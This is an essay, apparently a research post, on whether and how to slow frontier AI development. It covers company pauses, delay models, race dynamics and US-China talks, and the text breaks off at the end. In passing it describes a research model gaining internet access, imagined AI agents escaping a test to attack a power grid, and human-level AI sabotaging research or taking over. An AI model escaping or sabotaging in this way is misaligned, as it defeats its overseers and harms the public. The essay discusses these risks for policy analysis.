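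Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These results are consistent with Lifland's, allowing for the later milestone, but they aren't independent evidence that the model is right.

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do work that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they lose 12 days. Over five such waits, they would lose 60 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days per wait. Each wait therefore causes a longer delay as AI contributes more to research, and the total delay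 grows with each generation.

Postponing one training run delays AI progress even less. On the same invented figures, six weeks without the new model would set progress back about eight days. But researchers keep improving their methods during those weeks, so the run starts with better methods and recovers some of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimated delay of two to three days is slightly too low, but the reason it is small seems sound. Unused improvements also build up into an overhang.

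In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei nevertheless calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since six weeks could erase a large part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when somebody builds dangerous AI.

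### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

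OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection.

In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of its next pretraining run by six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

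Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping, though they may still have slowed down. Larsen and Dean offer a useful test: a measure slows AI only if it reduces an input to development, such as compute or labour, or makes developers use those inputs less efficiently.

By that test, the pause on releases hardly counts. Moving researchers to safety work counts, unless AI agents or new recruits replace them. OpenAI's pauses reduced the training it could do, though it could recover some of the loss if its researchers used the time to improve their methods.

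OpenAI's new monitoring may have a more lasting effect. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute this work needs, so a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less of it. This counts as slowing in Grace's sense because the rule is meant for safety but also takes time.

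None of this comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period wouldn't either. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap could provide one year. They think that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

Nobody can observe when dangerous AI would have arrived without a cap or a wait, so the best available evidence is the rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government track AI capabilities with an index like the one METR used at Anthropic, and adjust the compute rules in response. If scores kept rising at today's rate under a cap, the cap might still be working, because progress might otherwise have accelerated further. A clear fall in the rate would be much better evidence that the cap was slowing AI.

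## When extra time helps each plan and when it hurts

Measures that a company or government can take alone would delay dangerous AI by a few days to about a year. Whether the delay helps depends on what people do with the time and who else slows down.

Most people think of extra time as time for alignment research, but Carlsmith points out that how much time the research needs depends on who does it. If AI does most of the work, any rules that slow AI have to leave enough chips for that research and allow it to use good enough models. Enhancing human intelligence first would probably take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer could produce much faster researchers, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

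According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* also argues that a slower timeline would give governments time to work out policy and would lessen both mass job losses and the concentration of power. Delay brings these benefits only if governments use the extra time to prepare.

| Plan | What the time is for | Slowing that helps | Slowing that hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical work as AI is built | Studying current models, improving alignment methods and safety checks | Caps or waits that bind every leading company | Rules that bind only careful companies, or that restrict safety research |
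| One leading country or coalition | Making the leader's own AI safe before it enforces anything | Chip controls on rivals, then a pause by the leader while it is still ahead | A slowdown that binds only the leader |
| Defence and deterrence | Repairing software, installing air filters, agreeing on inspections | Limits on the most dangerous AI that leave defensive uses alone | Delays to defensive tools, or a slowdown on one side that upsets the balance |
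| Agreed slowdown | Negotiating, setting up inspections, then years of alignment work | Limits that both sides can check | A halt that lets spare chips pile up |
| International ban | Winning support and setting up enforcement before dangerous AI exists | Almost any early limit on chips or research | A brief pause that makes the problem look solved |

Every plan gains from some kind of slowing, so Futerman is right that slowing is useful across many theories of victory, provided it is the right kind. A limit that bound all the leading developers in every country and exempted safety research and defence would help nearly every plan in the table, but it is also the hardest kind to arrange. The easier kinds help some plans and hurt others, most obviously in the second and third rows.

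### When only the leader slows down

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, which is about the average American lead Epoch AI found. A new rule halves the leader's speed, while the rival's speed stays the same. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would otherwise have taken seven months, so its safety researchers gain seven months.

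A gentler rule would spread the same seven months over a longer period. However strict the rule is, a leader that slows alone gains exactly as much time as its lead, and by the end its rival has caught up. If the plan then requires the leader to police everyone else, the leader must stop slowing well before its rival catches up.

Slowing the rival changes the result a lot. If chip controls cut the rival to three-quarters of its former speed, the lead lasts 28 months and the safety researchers gain 14 months. A rival that depends on copying the leader's models may slow down even without controls. So a domestic slowdown needn't ruin a plan that depends on keeping the lead, but it works much better alongside measures that slow rivals.

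The same problem arises between companies. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out of the race can still do safety research that benefits everyone, and can devote more of its resources to it. But the companies still racing pose the same danger as before, and the one that left has older models to study.

### When defenders slow down too

Delaying a model that finds security flaws delays the repairs as well as the attacks. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could also backfire by leaving the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have reduced.

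Suppose defenders usually get a new model six months before criminals can download an equally good one. A pause then stops the leading companies from training new models for a year, but the makers of downloadable models keep going. After six months the criminals have caught up, and the defenders have no advantage for the rest of the year.

How much extra time helps defenders depends on what is slowed, which is a reason to choose carefully. A cap on the compute that AI companies use for research would shift chips to serving their customers, who include hospitals and software firms with code to repair. Releasing a new model to selected defenders first gives them a head start. Almost any delay helps with air filters and protective masks, because putting them in place takes years and doesn't depend much on better AI.

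A slowdown helps deterrence only if both sides slow by similar amounts, so that each has longer to notice a dangerous project and respond. If only one slows, it may fear that its rival is about to get decisively ahead, and that is when it would be most tempted to attack.

### When another year stops being worth it

Delay has a cost even if everyone slows down together. People go on dying of diseases that safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In Carlsmith's simplified comparison, another year of delay is worth it as long as

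fall in AI risk during the year > background risk during the year that safe AI would remove

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year of delay would only have to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades.

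Here is an invented example. The risk of catastrophe from AI starts at 20%, and safety work halves it every five years:

| Year of delay | AI risk at the start of the year | Fall during the year, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6.6% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.82% | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.72% | 0.09 |

Delay is worthwhile for about nine years if the background risk is 0.75%, and for about 24 years if it is 0.1%. The first year of delay prevents about 200 million expected deaths from AI but allows 60 million from other causes.

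In the first figure, the only loss from extinction is the death of everyone now alive, while the second includes the loss of the whole future. On the second view, a few more years of ordinary deaths matter much less than a small change in the chance of extinction. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, which favours the longer delay.

Other assumptions matter less than one might expect. If safe AI would prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the threshold falls by half and delay stays worthwhile for about five years longer. If the slowdown doubled the other existential risks, perhaps because people used existing AI to make biological weapons, delay would be worthwhile for about 19 years instead of 24.

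A slowdown could also preserve some of the benefits of AI. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year even though superintelligence is delayed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Growth that fast might well pay for medicine and defences that lower the background risk, which would make further delay less dangerous.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how fast the risk from AI is falling, or whether it is falling at all. But the rule does count against some very strict standards for resuming. Carlsmith objects to demands for something like a formal proof of safety, because the world could run more risk while waiting for the proof than the proof would remove.

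### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

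If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

People can also wait for the surgery to become safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. In this selection, a rate of 10% means that the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year:

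| Yearly fall in remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

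Long delays make sense in this model only if the starting risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. If the work goes very fast, it is soon finished, and if it goes very slowly, people die waiting for little improvement.

In the invented example, where a 20% risk halves every five years, Bostrom's formula recommends a delay of about two years, compared with nine in the earlier calculation, which used an annual death rate of 0.75%. Most of the difference arises because Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, or one death per 40 years of remaining life. Carlsmith thinks that is too high. For a delay of a few years he seems right, because the actual rate is 0.75% and will rise among people now alive only as they get older.

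Leaving out future generations matters more. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" in a question about the survival of humanity. He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people alive today want, since few organise their lives around reaching a future where they might live for centuries. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he left the case that includes future people for later work.

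Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair for the period before human-level AI, when Bostrom advises moving quickly. But Bostrom also recommends being ready to slow down once human-level AI exists, and the best choice in most of his models is to pause for months or a few years at that stage.

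The paper also shows why people who agree on all the risks might still disagree about timing. Somebody who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait for a cure, and so more reason to want an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the odds to improve. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay, because they have less to lose.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) presents an earlier model of the same kind, with a more worrying conclusion. Selfish people who value their own survival should rationally accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. In an invented example, someone who counts only present lives would launch AGI when the risk was nearly 6%, while someone who counts the whole future would wait until it fell to about 0.7%. Better safety methods might therefore lead a selfish developer to launch earlier,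 while the risk is still too high for humanity as a whole.

### If safety work stalls

The example assumes steady progress. Suppose instead that the risk halves to 10% in the first five years and then stays there because researchers run out of ideas. The first five years were still worth it, since they removed ten percentage points of risk and added about four points on the higher background figure, or half a point on the lower one. Each year after that adds background risk without reducing the 10%.

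Waiting might still be reasonable if it could lead to a breakthrough. Suppose ten more years might produce a discovery that halves the remaining risk, lowering it by five percentage points. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting adds about one point of risk, so it is worthwhile if the discovery has more than about a 20% chance. At 0.75% a year, waiting adds more than seven points, so it isn't worthwhile even if the discovery is certain.

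If the risk never falls, a temporary delay is pointless, and the choice is between launching and a permanent ban. Small changes in people's values can then determine which is better. In Bostrom's simplest model, with a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately. But if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch, because most of the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch then count for little.

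A worse possibility is that safety work only appears to succeed. Nate Soares, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. The estimated risk would then fall while the real risk didn't, and a long delay would end with developers confidently launching a dangerous system. Soares still thinks an agreed slowdown could be useful, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to impose a complete ban.

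### How much time politics allows

In practice, a delay is likely to end for political reasons long before it stops being worth it. *AI 2040* sketches alternatives to its main plan, Plan A, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises them. Plan A provides about ten years of extra time, while Plan B provides it only as long as a campaign against China works. Plan C is to spend the lead over competitors on safety, and Plan D is to race, with no time set aside for safety. According to the summary, the world is mostly still on Plan D.

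Plan C offers months of extra time. One American company acting alone can delay only by the few months it leads the others. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the government slowed all the American companies together, they could delay by up to a year before China caught up. This is a large gain, and it requires only domestic law.

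Even that is less than the two years Bostrom's formula gives for the invented example. Somebody who accepts his assumptions and thinks the risk starts at 20% should therefore want more delay than Plan C can provide. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves at the same rate, Bostrom's formula and the 0.75% figure both imply launching at once, while the 0.1% figure still justifies waiting about 14 years. Below some level of risk, the case for delay depends almost entirely on the interests of people who haven't been born.

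Having more political will is probably useful even if it doesn't lead to a full deal. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doesn't expect Plan A to happen, but thinks similar proposals and badly executed versions would still be good. In the summary of responses, he says verification and strong transparency are the most important parts.

### Overhang

A pause in training doesn't stop companies from making chips or researchers from finding better training methods. Suppose that every year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. After a two-year pause, developers could start with 16 times as much effective compute as they had when it began. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in steps and could have learned something from each new model along the way.

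So overhang can cancel much of a delay. If developers jump straight to where they would have been without the pause, it has delayed weaker systems by up to two years but stronger ones hardly at all. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme case, a pause could last until dangerous AI ran on ordinary consumer hardware, when governments would have no practical way to control it.

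This is a serious objection to a pause that covers only training. It is much weaker against measures that slow chip supply, or against a rule that lets developers resume gradually. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to picture one long pause after which the race starts again unchanged. He would prefer restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission for the next step. Methods would also improve more slowly during a pause if researchers couldn't run large experiments. Whatever people learned about alignment in those two years would still be available afterwards.

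Gradual resumption needs somebody to control the pace, and nobody does if a treaty collapses. This makes Davidson's warning about Plan A harder to answer than the usual version of the objection.

Grace lists a related argument that faster progress now might be safer because it would be smoother or would force slower progress later. If developers had already bought nearly every chip they could, they would have fewer left to buy for a sudden jump. The argument was easier to believe when people did all the research. Now that AI speeds up work on its own successors, going faster today also makes the period of fastest progress arrive sooner.

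### Losing ground to less careful developers

Grace attributes another objection to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. People who care about safety have the most influence over the friendliest and most careful companies, so a campaign to slow AI may slow those companies and leave the reckless ones in the lead. Rules that bind every company in a country largely solve this problem within that country, but they don't bind companies elsewhere.

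Algorithmic progress mostly determines how long a slowdown can last before outsiders catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if most of the world stopped large experiments, though automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident of holding back dangerous AI for a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, but he expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment.

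He also thinks that people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that slowing could help authoritarian states. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by ten percentage points and raises the chance of lasting authoritarian domination by five. The delay is then worth it unless the domination would be more than twice as bad as the takeover. Many people would accept this trade, but it would still make authoritarian domination more likely, and with other numbers they should refuse it.

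A badly designed rule can also reduce safety within a single country if it slows only the developers whom outsiders can inspect. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, which may be less open and perhaps less competent at alignment.

### Concentrated power

Carlsmith's biggest worry about slowing is that enforcing it could put too much power in a few hands. Ordinary domestic regulation is the least worrying case, because the regulator doesn't have to own the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. A company that slows down and gives up some of its own lead doesn't gain power over anyone else either.

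The danger grows if governments merge their AI work into one project, or if one country uses military superiority to impose the slowdown on others. There is some pressure toward either outcome because a neutral regulator is much harder to find between rival states than between companies. Governments could reduce the danger by dividing oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire on a set date.

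Racing also concentrates power quickly in whichever company or government wins. More time could let legislatures and courts set limits before anyone has that much power. Whether slowing AI raises or lowers this risk therefore depends on how it's done. A compute cap that applies equally to five companies probably lowers it, while a single national project with a mandate to hold everyone else back probably raises it.

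Bostrom raises the worry that a short pause might never end. The people who decide when to launch may always be fairly young and healthy, so waiting a few more decades would suit them. By then, a new generation would have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single government or international body controlled the timing. A slowdown that ends unless governments renew it would also make endless postponement harder.

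### Slowing early or late

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now, and his view depends on what safety researchers can study. Bostrom makes the same argument more formally. Until human-level AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on it. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a long period of slower progress as the easier problems run out. A pause would therefore gain the most safety per month just after that AI arrives and before developers scale it up or release it widely.

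People who applied the break-even rule in a slow period might conclude that delay was no longer worthwhile and miss the rapid progress that was about to start. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to speed up before human-level AI and then pause, because extra time is worth more later.

There are good reasons to start earlier than that. Once a company has a human-level system, spies can steal it, and it might escape or sabotage research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that a developer who continues until AI could take over the work, and only then pauses, probably runs a substantial risk of an AI takeover before reaching that point. If the developer is using up a short lead, the roadmap still calls this probably the least bad choice, because it leaves the most time for making the handover safe. That argument for waiting is weaker when more time is available.

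The later period may also be very short. If AI can speed up its own development, the months when a pause would be most useful could be over before a government agrees on a rule. Monitoring equipment takes time to prepare, so governments that want the option of a late pause have to start early. Another reason to pause now, according to Lifland, is to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

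Pausing too early can make it harder to pause later, when a pause would do more good. If nothing bad happens and researchers learn little, people may decide that the first pause was pointless and refuse to support another. Bostrom puts this first in his list of ways a pause could backfire. A pause in 2023 would have run that risk, though it could have given governments an extra year to set up inspections and track chips.

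By late 2026 that objection is much weaker, because alignment researchers have plenty to study. Nobody can tell how many months remain before a pause would be most valuable, and a plan to slow down at exactly the right moment has to work the first time. Slowing somewhat now and being ready to slow much more later is less efficient than a perfectly timed pause, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise the right moment.

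## Whether rival companies and governments would slow together

A company or country that slows alone can delay only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts. For a longer delay, its rivals have to slow too. Many people assume that they never would, and that each does better by racing no matter what the others do. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may make the problem look harder than it is, and can itself cause a race.

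### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does. So both go ahead, unless something outside the game, such as an enforceable treaty, changes their incentives. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but will hunt hare unless they expect the other to join in.

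Carlsmith gives an example of a race between two countries to build superintelligence, seen from one country's side. If that country wins, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival wins, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order falls somewhere between the ones the two countries would choose. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, because winning means both a lower risk of extinction and a world order it prefers. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% in exchange for a more favourable world order.

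Carlsmith doesn't score the outcomes, but invented scores make the comparison exact. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth 0.5, and a world in between is worth 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country's average scores are then:

| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country slows | 0.68 | 0.20 |
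| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does best by matching its rival's choice. If the rival sees the race the same way, this is a stag hunt. The country does better by slowing if it thinks the rival is more than about 46% likely to slow. A government that announces it will race because its rival obviously will gives the rival a good reason to race.

### What turns it back into a race

The result depends on what each player wants and believes. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

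| What changes | Best choice if the rival slows | Best choice if the rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Slow | Rush |
| The country thinks a world led by its rival is as bad as extinction | Rush | Rush |
| Slowing lowers the risk only to 40% | Rush | Rush |
| The country doesn't believe in the risk | Rush | Rush |
| The two projects could each cause extinction independently | Slow | Slow |

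On these scores, the country would race against a rival that slowed if it thought a world led by that rival was worth less than a ninth of one it led itself, which would take extreme hatred of the rival. It would also race if it expected slowing to leave the risk above about a third, and milder doubts about what the extra time would achieve could lead it to expect that. In either case, the game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. Each side would still rather have both slow than both race, so an enforceable agreement would help them.

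The last row gives more reason for hope. If either system could independently cause extinction, the total risk when both countries rush is 80%, and a country is better off slowing even if its rival doesn't. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't claim it describes the real race.

An agreement is hardest to reach with a player who sees no risk of extinction. That player scores 1 by rushing alone and 0.75 whether both sides rush or both slow, so it gains nothing from an agreement. If getting AI sooner has any benefit, it prefers a race. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players want a deal. One such player is enough to start a race between two, because the best response to a rival who rushes is to rush. To prevent this, the player who believes in the risk would have to change the other's mind or offer it something unrelated to safety,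 such as better terms of trade.

### What the companies said and signed

In September 2026, the heads of three rival companies all spoke in favour of slowing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, quit and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

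People in a stag hunt would say such things, but so would people in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone gains if the others slow down. The companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay came without any agreement that others would follow, which suggests that neither company thinks racing is always best. But these measures were short, and both companies had much to gain by staying ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion, though Altman said the company would delay its own share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

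Cooperation also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has four serious rivals and each is independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that all four do is 41%.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that a company developing frontier models should have:

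1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

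None of the four layers limits compute or makes a company wait before using a new model. A company could comply fully with the accord and still develop AI as fast as before, apart from the time the checks take. The outside auditors could, however, help verify a later promise to slow down. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any such promise, and a company that already has auditors could more easily let them do this.

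### Whether companies may agree to slow

Rivals in a stag hunt need to tell each other their plans, but competition law makes that risky. An agreement among competitors to limit output can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

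The suit doesn't show that such talks are illegal, but it could make companies' lawyers more cautious. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can also decide to slow down without an agreement with a competitor, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A law that required every company to slow would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

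Karpf has a different reason for wanting the government in charge. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but thinks they come second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, since other companies would have to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf would rather see regulators use the powers they have, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

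A rule isn't bad just because it suits Anthropic. Any law that brought every company up to the standard of the most careful one would favour that company. The criticism is stronger as an account of how rivals will react. When the leading company proposes that everyone slow down, the others may suspect that it wants to keep them behind. They also have little reason to slow down if the leader can withdraw its promise at any time. Both problems would be smaller if Congress set the pace.

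### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which presumably also gives Beijing a reason to be guarded. The first dialogue took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

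Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (the Chinese announcement is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

A hotline between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might take this for an attack by the US government unless it was warned. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China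 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised the same problem in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). It argued that the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't comply. The commentary was fairly optimistic, saying that both sides were willing and that the main question was how to proceed.

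Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next round of talks as due that month. It suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would be a small step towards slowing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump also asked for more cooperation on AI, but in a speech at the same summit he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders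 had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

Xi's position is what one would expect from a government that would slow if its rival did, but it is weak evidence because China is behind and would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Trump's remarks are closer to those of the player who doesn't believe in the risk, or at least doesn't think it is large. If, as Chan told Congress, Chinese policymakers aren't trying to build human-level general AI, the United States may be racing against a country that isn't rushing to build it. On Carlsmith's numbers, the United States should slow down in that case.

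### Chip controls and mutual trust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. The best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said China had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

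These controls slow China, so the United States could slow down for longer without falling behind. But they also make it harder to persuade China that the United States wants both countries to slow. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, called it a contradiction to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. China might also see a joint slowdown under these controls as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, much as Anthropic's rivals might be suspicious of its proposals.

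The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits that both sides can check. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over chips unresolved.

### What each side can check now

Neither the hotline nor the pledge about military decisions includes inspections. The hotline relies on each government to report its own incidents, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a human approved a strike or merely watched the software carry it out.

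Each side can already find the other's largest data centres, track some chip sales, and test the models the other releases. Until monitoring equipment like Plan A's is ready, an agreement would have to rely on what is visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres.

Verification can help even when it can't prevent cheating, as long as it gives the other side time to respond. In the scores above, a country that slows while its rival rushes gets 0.20. Suppose it could detect the cheating early and start racing again, so that it got 0.30 instead. Slowing would then be the better choice if the chance that its rival would slow were above 22%, rather than 46%.

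The hotline might help build up to this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963. It limited no weapons, but in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline may not have led to the treaty, though, since both agreements probably came out of the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments the year before.

### The valley of doom

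The "valley of doom" argument is that learning more about AI may lead a government to race harder before it slows down. The argument concerns how "awake" the US government is to the possibility of superintelligence, and to the idea that whoever builds it first could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

A government that pays little attention to superintelligence can still slow AI in response to ordinary complaints. A government that understands how powerful superintelligence could be, but mainly fears a rival getting it first, will probably speed up. Concerns about national survival tend to override other concerns, as they overrode civil liberties after the terrorist attacks of 2001. A government that understands this power is likely to slow down only if it also understands that its own AI could be a threat.

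In Carlsmith's game, the middle position is dangerous because a government that thinks losing the race would be a disaster, but ignores the risk of extinction, will rush whatever its rival does. Once it also believes in that risk, slowing together can become its best option.

The argument identifies three routes to slowing:

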